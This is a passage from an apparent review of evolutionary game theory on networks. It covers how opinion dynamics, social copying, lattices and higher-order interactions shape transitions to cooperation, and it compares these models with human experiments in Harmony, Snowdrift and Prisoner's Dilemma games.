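Opinions in favour of defecting could instead spread more easily. With β = 0.3, the equations are a mirror image of those for β = 0.7, and the Harmony game with T = S = 0.5 would settle at 89% cooperators, compared with full cooperation when only payoffs matter. Just under half of the population would say they favour cooperating. The model shows the effect of a bias towards cooperation but gives no reason to expect one, and a media campaign could promote either opinion.

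As the alignment strength γ approaches 1, players align their strategies and opinions so often that the two become identical, and the mixture that depends on the gap between them cannot persist. With β = 0.7, full defection becomes stable again in harsh games once γ exceeds 0.4. A stronger wish to be consistent can therefore reduce cooperation, because players who see defection succeed also change their opinions to match.

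### Copying for social reasons

Vilone, Ramasco and their co-workers had already combined payoffs with social influence in simpler models without separate opinions. With probability q, a player copies a random neighbour regardless of payoffs, which is social copying. Otherwise, it copies its best-earning neighbour, a strategic rule called unconditional imitation.

Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2012), in *Social and strategic imitation*, began with a game in which two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Neither action is better, so the only question is whether the population agrees on one. The answer depended on the network:

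| Network | Strategic copying only | Social copying only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | agreement in one step | lasting mixture | agreement |
| One- or two-dimensional lattice | frozen in separate domains | agreement | agreement |
| Random or scale-free | frozen without agreement | long-lived mixture | agreement |

On random and scale-free networks, players reach agreement only with both strategic and social copying. Strategic copying creates local majorities, and social copying keeps them from freezing. Agreement came fastest at an intermediate q. Below that value, the number of links between players who disagreed fell as a power of time, and above it the number fell exponentially.

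But players can agree without cooperating. Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014), in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, applied the same mixture to a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.4, S = 0 and a payoff of up to 0.5 for mutual defection. In most of their networks of 3,000 players, everyone ended up making the same choice. When the payoff for mutual defection was low, that choice was often cooperation, even though any single player could have gained by defecting. If q was also high, the population instead remained a changing mixture of cooperators and defectors, which lasted for a time that grew exponentially with the population's size.

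This benefit for cooperation depended on copying the best-earning neighbour. When strategic copying followed the replicator rule, social copying made cooperation less likely, and at most 15% of runs ended in full cooperation. Under death–birth updating, a population was slightly more likely to end in full defection than in full cooperation. In a well-mixed population, everyone always defected.

In a well-mixed population, random copying favours neither strategy, so on average it only slows the change that payoffs cause. A Harmony population should therefore still reach full cooperation, and a Snowdrift population should still reach x_e.

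Adding Amato and colleagues' bias to this kind of model would favour cooperation, but not make it bistable in the same way. In a well-mixed population where social copying is biased and strategic copying follows their game rule, the direction of change depends on the sign of

(1 − q)tanh[k g(x)] + q(2β − 1)

The second term is a constant, like the shift Δ on a regular network, and g(x) is a straight line, so the whole expression can cross zero at most once. In the two-layer model, full cooperation and a mixed population can both be stable because players' stated opinions can differ from their actions.

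### Other links between influence and payoffs

In the two-layer model, opinions affect strategies directly. In other studies, a second layer acts through payoffs, and the correlation between the layers matters there too.

Kleineberg and Helbing (2017), in *Topological enslavement in evolutionary games on correlated multiplex networks*, had players play the same game on up to 16 layers, with a separate strategy on each. Players copied a neighbour's strategy on one layer, but judged the neighbour by its average payoff over all layers. When the same players were hubs on every layer, the game's payoffs no longer affected the outcome. Starting from 50% cooperation, both the Harmony game (T = S = 0.5) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.5, S = −0.5) ended with about 50%.

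Suppose a hub, a player with many neighbours, cooperates on one layer and defects on another. Its neighbours see its high overall payoff and copy it on both layers, even though defecting is the worse choice in a Harmony game. Almost all players on a layer end up cooperating, or almost all end up defecting, depending on what its hubs did at first. When 30% of players cooperated at first, about 30% of the layers became cooperative. With only two layers, as in the opinion model, the results resembled those for a single network.

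Social pressure can also reduce the gain from defecting. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (Pereda and Muller, 2026) models cooperators who may become vigilant if enough players around them already are. The more vigilant players there are around a cooperator, the less a defector earns from it. In sparse random networks, counting neighbours' neighbours as well as neighbours raised the critical temptation by about 36%, provided that the game and vigilance layers had the same links. When the layers were unrelated, the longer range did not help. Pereda (2016) found in *On the evolution of cooperation under social pressure in multiplex networks* that vigilance can even lower cooperation, depending on how players' degrees on the two layers are correlated.

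Pereda and Muller add up the pressure from all distances, so extending the range also increases the total pressure. When they averaged the pressure instead, extending the range made almost no difference. Their result is therefore better evidence that stronger pressure helps than that pressure from further away does.

Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, modeled opinions that have nothing to do with cooperation. Two opinions compete on the second layer, and one has an advantage. The layers interact only because players copy those with a high total payoff from both. Under weak selection, introducing an opinion with an advantage can make it easier or harder for cooperation to take over. Across all possible six-player networks, it was harder in 63% of the cases where cooperation could succeed at all, and easier in the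 rest. On a ring of ten players, doubling the new opinion's fitness lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation only slightly, from 2.67 to 2.57. The large, one-sided effects in the model of Amato and colleagues thus depend on opinions being about cooperation, as well as on the bias.

Opinions about cooperation can support it even without any bias, but they then support defection as well. *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas* (Davidson, Zino and colleagues, 2026) describes players who choose the action and opinion that suit them best, instead of copying others. They care about their payoff in a public goods game, agreement with their neighbours' opinions, and consistency between their own opinion and action. Full defection is always an equilibrium when nobody is attached to a prior opinion. According to the paper's formula, full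 cooperation is also an equilibrium if players give their payoff little enough weight. For example, if each contribution returns half its cost to the contributor and the other two motives count equally, the payoff can have at most a fifth of the total weight for full cooperation to be an equilibrium.

Opinion influence can also prevent full cooperation where payoffs favour it. Gargiulo and Ramasco (2012), in *Influence of opinion dynamics on the evolution of games*, gave each of 5,000 players an opinion from −1 to 1, which set their probability of cooperating. Players moved their opinion halfway towards that of someone who had earned at least as much, but only if the two opinions were already close. In a group game with the incentives of a Harmony game, players came to cooperate when they simply imitated success, but in this model a small number kept favouring defection. They ignored higher-earning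 cooperators whose opinions were too far from their own. This group dissolved when players listened to more distant opinions.

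## How is the boundary between the two regimes found, and how sharp is it?

In a well-mixed population, the boundary is the point where full cooperation stops being stable. The equations give its exact location and show whether the share of cooperators then falls smoothly or drops at once. For most networks, researchers have to locate the boundary by simulation. Because simulations include a limited number of players and run for a limited time, they can misplace the boundary or make a smooth change look like a jump.

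### What the equations predict at T = 1

In a Snowdrift game, the share of cooperators settles at x_e = S/(S + T − 1). As T falls to 1, this share rises to 100%. Just below T = 1, full cooperation is stable and the formula gives an impossible share above 100%. The change at T = 1 is a transcritical bifurcation, in which two equilibria meet and exchange stability, so the final share of cooperators does not jump.

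It can change very steeply, though. At T = 1 the slope of x_e is −1/S, so when S is small, a slight rise in T removes many cooperators:

| | S = 0.9 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at T = 1 | −1.1 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Cooperators at T = 1.05 | 95% | 89% | 67% |
| Cooperators at T = 1.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Cooperators at T = 1.2 | 82% | 67% | 33% |

On the grid that Roca and colleagues used, with steps of 0.05, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population at S = 0.05 drops from 100% to 50% between two neighbouring points. A finer scan would show the values in between. Another check is to plot the number of defectors per cooperator, which is (T − 1)/S at equilibrium. For every positive S, it rises from zero in a straight line as T increases past 1. A well-mixed population jumps only at exactly S = 0, from full cooperation just below T = 1 to full defection just above.

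The population also changes slowly near the boundary. In a Harmony game, the last few defectors die out at the rate 1 − T, so at T = 0.99 their number halves about every 69 time units. At T = 1 their share falls only as 1/(St), where t is time. With S = 0.4, defectors still make up 2.5% of the population after 100 time units. Defectors may therefore remain at the end of a short run even in games where they eventually die out.

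The transition happens the same way in other models. *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (2024) studies a Snowdrift game with different delays for cooperators and defectors. When the defectors' delay exceeds a critical value, full cooperation becomes stable and a mixed equilibrium loses its stability.

### When the equations predict a jump

A jump between full cooperation and a mixture requires an unstable equilibrium between them. Either the mixture and the unstable equilibrium vanish together in a saddle-node bifurcation, or the unstable equilibrium reaches x = 1. The second case is a transcritical bifurcation, as in a continuous transition, but it leaves no stable state near full cooperation.

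In the opinion model of Amato and colleagues at S = −0.2, full cooperation breaks down at T = 1.03 if T rises slowly but returns only at T = 0.77 if T falls again. Physicists call this dependence on the direction of change hysteresis. A smooth transition has no hysteresis because there is only one stable state at each T.

*On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2009) lists six routes by which changing payoffs can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a more cooperative game. Taxes or repeated encounters might change the payoffs in this way.

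| Route | Games passed through | What happens to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Harmony | jumps from 0 to 100% |
| 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt | jumps to 100%, but only if a disturbance lifts it over the tipping point |
| 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift | rises smoothly from 0 |
| 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Harmony | rises smoothly from 0 to 100% |
| 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Harmony | jumps to 100%, at the latest on entering Harmony |
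| 6 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Harmony, Stag Hunt | rises smoothly to 100% and stays there |

Route 1 needs S to rise above 0 at the very moment that T falls below 1. This is less of a coincidence than it seems. In the most common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a benefit, and then S + T = 1. Regular networks under weak selection add Δ to S and subtract it from T, which leaves the sum unchanged, so the game moves straight through the corner where all four classes meet. If S + T is above 1, the same shift leads through Snowdrift, and if it is below 1, through Stag Hunt. (Helbing and Lozano print these last two cases the other way round.)

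On all six routes, x = 0 or x = 1 changes its stability. Helbing and Lozano also describe a case where neither does. Social pressure lowers the gain from defecting, most strongly when nobody cooperates and not at all when everyone does. With K for the strength of the pressure, the payoff advantage of cooperators becomes

g(x) = x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S + 2Kx(1 − x)

The last term is the same hump that three-player games produce in the model of Civilini and colleagues. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, full defection is stable and full cooperation unstable for every K. Yet at K = 1 a new pair of equilibria appears at x = 50%, and for larger K they lie at

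x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 1/K)

The upper equilibrium is stable. Because of the square root, the two equilibria separate quickly and are already at 45% and 55% when K = 1.01. Testing only whether a lone cooperator or a lone defector can spread would miss this mixture.

### What a simulation has to check

If there is only one stable outcome, runs that start with few cooperators should end with the same share of cooperators as runs that start with many. If the final shares differ, either both outcomes are stable or the runs were too short. Amato and colleagues used this comparison to outline their bistable region.

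A simulation that starts from a random arrangement can miss the stable outcome, whatever its initial share of cooperators. The winning arrangement may grow only from a cluster that rarely forms by chance, and a small lattice may not contain one. *Emerging solutions from the battle of defensive alliances* (2023), a simulation study of competing strategies, therefore also starts from prepared arrangements and accepts a solution as stable only if different starts lead to it.

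Averages over many runs can also mislead. If 50 runs end in full cooperation and 50 in full defection, the average is 50% cooperation, although no run ended in a mixture. A histogram of the final shares of cooperators shows the two outcomes separately, but two peaks do not prove that payoffs make both outcomes stable. In *Instability in Evolutionary Games*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2012) simulated a population in which payoffs play no part. At each step, a newcomer copies a random player, or with a small probability does the opposite, and a random player leaves. The population spent most of its time near full cooperation or full defection and swung between the two.

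Their equations give a flat histogram when the error probability is 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of players, and two peaks when errors are rarer. With 100 players, two peaks appear when the error probability is below about 1%. Enlarging the population at a fixed error probability shows whether the peaks come from chance or from payoffs, because peaks from chance merge into one while peaks from payoffs become narrower.

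Population size also shifts the apparent boundary. *Frequency-Dependent Selection at Rough Expanding Fronts* (2015) simulates a public goods game at the edge of a population spreading into empty space, and places the boundary where half the runs end in cooperation. Close to this boundary, the patches of cooperators and defectors become very wide, and once they are as wide as the front, one strategy takes over. Defectors won over a wider range of payoffs on a front of 1,000 sites than the study estimates they would on an infinitely long front, based on how the results change with size.

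In a bistable game, chance can lead a population that starts near the dividing line to either outcome. The range of starting points where this happens narrows as 1/√N, where N is the population size. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, by Pablo Villegas and Sandro Meloni, gives a formula for this. Its example is a three-player game in which full defection and a mix of cooperators and defectors are both stable, and the dividing line is at 21% cooperators. In a population of 500, the chance of reaching the mix rises from 5% to 95% as the starting share of cooperators goes from 9% to 34%. In a population of 50,000, the same rise occurs between 20% and 22%.

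Finally, the runs have to be long enough. Hauert deliberately stopped his after 48 steps, so that effects could not travel around the lattice and its limited size would not influence the results. Roca and colleagues reject this reasoning. Near a boundary, clusters of cooperators may need a long time to fill the lattice, so a run that reaches its final state cannot avoid the effects of limited size. Size matters because a larger lattice is more likely to start with a favourable cluster, and only simulations of larger lattices can test for that. Stopping early only adds an error of unknown size. The study of defensive alliances needed between 10,000 and 2 million steps, on lattices of 400 to 3,600 players a side.

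### Mixtures that last a long time but not forever

Imitation in a finite population always ends in full cooperation or full defection, so a simulation's result can depend on how long it runs. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, measured how long populations take to reach one of these states in Snowdrift and other games under the Fermi rule, with a selection strength of 10. On a square lattice, the average time rose sharply at certain costs of cooperating. Many runs ended quickly. In other cases, the share of cooperators averaged over 1,000 runs stayed on a plateau for a very long time before it moved. Cheng and colleagues call this plateau a quasi-equilibrium and point out that earlier studies had reported such plateaus as stable shares.

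Cheng and colleagues explain the plateau by treating each arrangement of strategies on the lattice as a state of a random process. With N players there are 2^N arrangements, and two of them, all cooperators and all defectors, are absorbing. A population that has settled on the plateau leaves it with nearly the same small probability at every step. If that probability is one in a million, the plateau lasts about a million steps on average. They calculated this probability for lattices of 9 and 16 players, and it predicted the measured times well.

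Simulating a modified game gives the height of the plateau. Whenever the population becomes uniform, the simulation returns it to its arrangement one step earlier. With this change, the average share of cooperators settles quickly. In an example with 36 players, T = 1.41 and S = 0.59, this average matched the plateau of the original game.

These results come from very small lattices and don't contradict the mixtures that others have found in populations of 10,000. How a mixture's lifetime grows with population size N is a better test of whether it persists than a single long run. If the lifetime hardly grows with N, the population is only moving slowly toward a uniform state. In a well-mixed Snowdrift population the lifetime grows exponentially with N, but at T = 1 it grows only as √N updates per player. Villegas and Meloni find the same √N law at the other edge of the Snowdrift quadrant,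 S = 0.

Near a boundary where the share of cooperators jumps, a population can hold a steady mix for a long time and then change abruptly. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), each player on a lattice revises its strategy with probability p at each step. Cooperators and defectors coexist above a threshold of about p = 0.905. Just below it, they seem to coexist for a while before cooperation collapses. The time before this collapse grows exponentially as p approaches the threshold, and the share of cooperators jumps there.

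### How cooperators die out on a lattice

Cooperators who are close to dying out on a lattice behave like an infection. A cooperator can pass its strategy to a neighbouring defector or lose it by copying one, and once the last cooperator has gone, imitation cannot bring cooperation back. The contact process, a standard epidemic model that *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* uses as an introductory example, works the same way. Physicists conjecture that when a system of this kind dies out smoothly, it normally belongs to the directed percolation class, whose members follow the same power laws near the threshold even though their rules and thresholds can be very different.

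Villegas and Meloni derive an equation for rare cooperators that has the form this class requires. Cooperators multiply at a rate proportional to S, and the random fluctuations in their share, x, are proportional to √x. The payoffs change only the coefficients. In a well-mixed population, cooperators therefore appear as soon as S is above 0, where the Prisoner's Dilemma gives way to Snowdrift.

Simulations tested this on a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, starting each run with a single cooperator among defectors. They used T = 1.1 and the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 1, with hundreds of millions of runs on lattices of up to 4,096 players a side. Each run stopped before the cooperators could reach the edge, so lattice size did not affect the results. At the threshold, three quantities should follow power laws in time, which are straight lines on log-log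 axes. Away from the threshold, the lines bend. They were straight at S = 0.0375.

| Quantity | Power of time, two-player game | Three-player game | Directed percolation in two dimensions | Well-mixed theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any cooperator is left | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Average number of cooperators over all runs | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Squared radius of the surviving clusters | 1.135 | 1.134 | 1.1325 | 1 |

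When a run lasts ten times as long, the chance that cooperation survives falls by a factor of about 2.8. The number of cooperators averaged over all runs still rises by a factor of 1.7, because the surviving clusters have grown. In the surviving runs alone, the number of cooperators rises nearly fivefold while the area they cover grows almost fourteenfold, so the clusters become less dense as they spread.

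The two games have matching exponents but different thresholds. In the three-player game, where players on each small triangle play together, cooperators need S above 0.262.

Between S = 0 and S = 0.0375, cooperators die out even though the two-player game is a Snowdrift game. A well-mixed population with S = 0.0375 would have 27% cooperators. Ohtsuki and Nowak's weak-selection correction for pairwise comparison correctly predicts a threshold above zero but puts it at 0.02, about half as high. The range of S in which cooperators die out widens at higher T. In the lattice simulations of Fu and colleagues, with eight neighbours and the replicator rule, it extends to S = 0.22 at T = 1.78.

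Another exponent describes how steeply cooperation rises above the threshold. The share of cooperators is proportional to the distance from the threshold in a well-mixed population, and to that distance to the power 0.58 on a two-dimensional lattice. Moving ten times closer to the threshold therefore divides the share by ten in a well-mixed population but only by about four on the lattice. The lattice curve is vertical where it reaches zero, so a coarse scan can easily show a jump where there is none.

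The exponents also indicate how long a run must be. Near the threshold, the limited size of a lattice with L players a side starts to matter after roughly L^1.77 steps. That is about 1,000 steps for Hauert's 51 players a side, which agrees with the minimum Roca and colleagues found. It is about 3,400 steps for their own lattices of 100 a side, which they ran for 10,000 steps.

### The edge of full cooperation

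The same argument applies to rare defectors among cooperators. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, varied T at S = 0, the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. Each player played against its four neighbours and itself, so each cooperator earned an extra 1. With a selection strength of 2, everybody cooperated up to T = 1.27, cooperators and defectors coexisted up to T = 1.66, and everybody defected above that. Both transitions were smooth, with measured exponents of 0.62 and 0.59, close to the 0.58 of directed percolation.

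Near full cooperation, the remaining defectors form small groups. As on the ring that Zhong and colleagues simulated, a neighbour soon copies a lone defector, and then one of the two returns to cooperation. As this repeats, the group moves across the lattice and can split, merge with another group or disappear, much like an infection passing from host to host. Playing against oneself favours cooperators, so the threshold of 1.27 does not carry over to the usual game, but the exponents should.

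At a selection strength of 10, Szabó and Tőke could not confirm the power law near full cooperation. The share of cooperators also had steps at values of T such as 4/3 and 3/2, where the payoffs of two local arrangements become equal. These steps got sharper as selection became stronger. Because they lie inside the mixed region, a sharp drop in cooperation need not mark the boundary of a regime.

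Equations that track small groups of players can also be misleading. Szabó and Tőke calculated the frequencies of all patterns on groups of two to six neighbouring players. With groups of four and six, cooperators disappeared smoothly, but with groups of five they disappeared in a jump that the simulations did not show. The equations leave out long-range correlations, which matter most near a threshold.

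Pair approximation can make large errors. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki tracked the value of T at which cooperators die out when S is just below 0. On the square lattice, this threshold was highest at a selection strength of about 3 and fell to 1 for both very strong and very weak selection. Pair approximation put it near 2 for very strong selection, while approximations that track blocks of four or nine players gave the right shape. On a lattice of overlapping triangles, the threshold rose steadily with selection strength, up to T = 1.5.

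A lattice can replace a jump with two smooth transitions. In a public goods game for groups of five, a well-mixed population jumps from full defection to full cooperation when the multiplier on contributions passes 5. According to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), cooperators on a square lattice survive once the multiplier is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors once it is above 5.49. Both changes are continuous, and the population is mixed between the two thresholds.

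Smooth transitions depend on chance in the update rule. Under unconditional imitation, Roca and colleagues report that cooperators disappear in a jump.

### Real jumps and where they occur

Three-player games can turn the smooth onset of cooperation at S = 0 into a jump. In Villegas and Meloni's example, T = 1.1 and a player who faces one cooperator and one defector earns 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting. If fewer than one game in eleven involves three players, cooperators appear gradually as S rises above 0. Above that share, they appear in a jump. The transition changes from smooth to abrupt at a tricritical point, which has its own critical exponents.

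If one game in five involves three players, the well-mixed equations predict a jump from full defection to 55% cooperators as S rises through 0. If S then falls, the mixture persists until S = −0.025, where it still has 33% cooperators, and then disappears.

Civilini and colleagues attributed such jumps to group interactions. Villegas and Meloni built a model that produces them from pairwise encounters alone, by letting encounters leave short-lived traces:

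- Two cooperators who meet leave a trace that can turn a defector into a cooperator.
- A cooperator and a defector who meet leave a trace that can turn a cooperator into a defector.
- A defector who comes across the first kind of trace leaves another that also turns cooperators into defectors.

The traces fade at a constant rate. Their numbers settle at x², x(1 − x) and x²(1 − x), so the model contains the same powers of x that a three-player game produces in a single encounter. With suitable rates, its equilibria exactly match those of the three-player game. In simulations of 20,000 players at S = −0.1, both models jumped to about 50% cooperators when a third of the games involved three players, and both needed the same starting share of cooperators to reach that level.

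On a lattice, a jump need not occur where the equations predict. In a well-mixed population, a mixture can last as long as it is stable against small disturbances. On a lattice, a region with a mixed population can border a region of defectors. If the front between them moves into the mixed region, defectors eventually take over, even though the mixture is stable by itself. The jump occurs at the parameter value where the front does not move in either direction.

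Villegas and Meloni's equation gives a rough estimate of the difference if we ignore chance and assume that strategies spread between neighbouring places like heat. With S = −0.1 and T = 1.1, the mixture first becomes possible when 33% of games involve three players, and the front between the mixture and the defectors stands still at 39%. Between those two values, a lattice that starts with the mixture everywhere can keep it for a long time, but any large enough patch of defectors will spread.

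*Tricritical directed percolation* describes such fronts in a modified contact process. The parameters determine which region grows, and the front stays still only at the transition. The study also shows that a hysteresis test needs a weak source of activity, because a simulation cannot leave an absorbing state without one. In a game, occasional mistakes by the players would provide it. On a line of players, random fluctuations can remove the jump. *First-order transitions in fluctuating 1+1-dimensional nonequilibrium systems* discusses models where the well-mixed equations predict a jump but the simulated transition is smooth.

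### Triangles that produce many outcomes

On some networks, a wide range of outcomes replaces the two on either side of a jump. Wenjia Rao and Jianneng Huang show this in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*. They built a network of triangles in which players had about four neighbours each and played in pairs and in groups of three. In the simplicial complex, each group of three was one of the triangles, while in the hypergraph each group joined random players. The benefit from a group grew with the square of its share of cooperators.

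In 3,000 runs of each version near the transition, most runs on the hypergraph ended close to full defection or close to full cooperation, while the final shares of cooperators on the simplicial complex were spread over the whole range between. When the benefit grew with the square root of the share instead, the transition was smooth on both structures, and the triangles only widened the distribution.

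Two runs can both end with 40% cooperators but have different players cooperating, which a histogram of shares doesn't show. So for 10,000 pairs of runs, Rao and Huang also counted how many players ended with the same strategy in both. On the hypergraph, the two runs in most pairs were either very similar or very different, as expected with two outcomes. On the simplicial complex, the overlap took many intermediate values, so the runs had ended in many different arrangements.

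The players with the most group games were chosen as the first cooperators. When 10% to 20% of players cooperated at the start, cooperation rarely survived on the hypergraph but often did on the simplicial complex, because cooperators in overlapping triangles support each other. When 30% to 50% cooperated at the start, cooperation often spread to almost everyone on the hypergraph but rarely did on the simplicial complex, where the benefits of group games stay within the neighbourhood. Replacing 5% of the triangle groups with random ones changed little, but replacing 20% brought back the two separate outcomes.

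It is less certain how long the intermediate arrangements last. Each run in Rao and Huang's hysteresis tests had 150,000 updates, or about 190 to 300 for each of the 500 to 800 players. Roca and colleagues found that 1,000 or more updates per player were necessary on lattices of 2,601 players, so longer runs might let some of the intermediate populations reach one of the two uniform states. Hysteresis was much weaker on the simplicial complex but did not vanish.

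## Do people behave as these models assume?

People behave only partly as these models assume. In experiments, they cooperate far more in Harmony games than in Snowdrift games, but they still defect about one time in five in Harmony games. Average cooperation in Snowdrift games is close to the predicted level, though partly for reasons that have little to do with the theory. Most experiments on networks have found little sign that players copy neighbours who earn more, an assumption on which the predicted effects of hubs and of many lattices depend.

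### One experiment across all four games

For *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues recruited 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Each person played 13 to 18 rounds on a tablet, each round with a new anonymous opponent and payoffs drawn at random from a grid of 121 games. With mutual cooperation set to 1 and mutual defection to 0, the grid covers T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, the same square that Roca and colleagues simulated. The two choices appeared only as colours, and points earned players tickets in a lottery for shopping vouchers.

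The researchers then described each person by four numbers, their average cooperation in each class of game, and let an algorithm sort people into groups without telling it what types to expect. It found five:

| Type | Share of people | Harmony | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | cooperate only if S is at least T | defect | defect | defect |
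| Pessimist | 21% | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Optimist | 20% | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Trustful | 17% | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Undefined | 12% | half the time | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| **Cooperation if all kept to these rules** | | 87% | 44% | 43% | 23% |
| **Cooperation observed** | | 80% | 40% | 46% | 29% |
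| **Cooperation at equilibrium** | | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Optimists go for the highest payoff on offer, and pessimists avoid the lowest. The envious type is the largest and accounts for much of the defection in Harmony games. If T = 0.75 and S = 0.25, someone who defects against a cooperator earns 0.75 instead of 1, but the cooperator gets only 0.25. The defector gives up a quarter of a point to finish half a point ahead. The researchers interpret this as envy, and they also mention lack of trust. Harmony games with T above S are also the ones that end in full defection when players reproduce after every game.

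A group version of the Harmony game gave a similar result. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes an experiment in which each player would have earned most by contributing everything to a common pot. Players contributed more than in the usual game, but contributions did not reach 100%, and players still saw the others in their group as competitors.

The 40% cooperation in Snowdrift supports the theory less than it appears to. The equilibrium share x_e ranges from almost 0 to almost 100% across the Snowdrift quadrant and happens to average 50%. If people followed the rules in the table, 44% would cooperate in every Snowdrift game, regardless of T and S. The rules also suggest that the mixture consists mostly of people who always cooperate or always defect in Snowdrift, as network models assume, rather than people who randomise.

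Each person made only about three choices per class of game, so some people were probably put in the wrong group. The groups themselves seem more reliable, because the same five emerged when the researchers left out up to 55% of the players, and none emerged when they shuffled the choices between people. The experiment also measured only first reactions, since nobody played the same game often enough to learn from it, whereas the equilibria describe where a population ends up after people have copied each other many times.

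### Snowdrift in the laboratory

*Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007) compared Snowdrift with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the experiment, 96 students in Lausanne played 12 rounds with the same anonymous partner, with 24 pairs in each game. The rescaled payoffs were T = 1.5 and S = 0.5 in Snowdrift, and T = 1.33 and S = −0.33 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Students cooperated 48% of the time in Snowdrift, where x_e is 50%, and 29% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the one-shot prediction is zero.

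People who tossed a coin would also cooperate 50% of the time, so an experiment with these payoffs can't distinguish the theory from random choice. Two drivers who play repeatedly could also reach 50% by taking turns shovelling, which with these payoffs earns them as much on average as always shovelling together. The students mostly did not take turns. Their average earnings imply that both defected in about 27% of rounds, as expected if each cooperated 48% of the time independently of the other.

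Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, ran a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Snowdrift game online with 286 people in groups of four. In each of six rounds, players put between 0 and 10 units into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. In the Snowdrift game, nobody earned anything unless the group's contributions reached 10. A player whose partners gave nothing therefore earned 5 by giving everything and 0 by giving nothing. Contributions averaged around 6 units and changed little from round to round, with some evidence that they were lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

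Neither experiment used a network. In *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) had 320 students play repeated Snowdrift games in groups of five. Each student played against the other four, which amounts to a very small well-mixed population. The study found severe punishment better than mild punishment only when cooperation was very unlikely without it. In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) wrote that there was little experimental evidence on games like Snowdrift on networks. The evidence on how people respond to neighbours comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, including two experiments at S = 0, the border with Snowdrift.

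### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues put 400 students in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice with joined edges. Each student played four neighbours for 25 rounds and saw what those neighbours chose and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 they changed every round.

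In the first rounds, 62% of choices matched the rule of copying the best earner in the neighbourhood. The share that did not match fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to about 15% by the end. But people also switched when all their neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Cooperators surrounded by four cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though this figure comes from only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, based on 1,400 cases. With so much spontaneous switching, clusters of cooperators could not last. Cooperation started at about 70% whether neighbours were fixed or changing, and its decline did not differ significantly between the two.

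When neighbours made different choices, the chance of switching rose with the payoff difference. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule to this relationship and found a selection strength of about 1.2, which they consider too high for weak-selection results to apply in every case.

Grujić and colleagues then reanalysed the groups with fixed neighbours together with two larger experiments:

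| Experiment | Players | Neighbours | Rounds | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 240, in 15 groups | 4 | 25 | T = 1.5, S = −0.5 |
| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 47 | T = 1.43, S = 0 |
| Zaragoza | 625 | 4 | 52 | T = 1.43, S = 0 |

In all three, cooperation started at 55% to 70% and fell to between 15% and 35%. The Madrid payoffs easily meet the condition (T − S below 5/3) under which unconditional imitation spreads cooperation on such a lattice, yet cooperation declined there too.

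Across the experiments, 63% to 76% of choices matched the choice of the best earner nearby. To see how many of these matches were coincidence, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's sequence of choices but moved the players to random places on the lattice, 1,000 times. The shuffled players matched their new neighbours about as often as the real players had matched theirs.

One pattern did disappear when Grujić and colleagues shuffled the positions, so it must reflect a response to neighbours. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and their neighbours' choices made little difference. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

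Moody behaviour could also explain why the Fermi rule fits. A cooperator among defectors sees little cooperation and earns less than the neighbours. A cooperator who then defects may be copying them or just reacting to how they played. When Grujić and colleagues compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the payoff difference no longer had an effect. Simulated moody players produced a curve like the Fermi rule's, but simulated players who followed the Fermi rule did not behave moodily.

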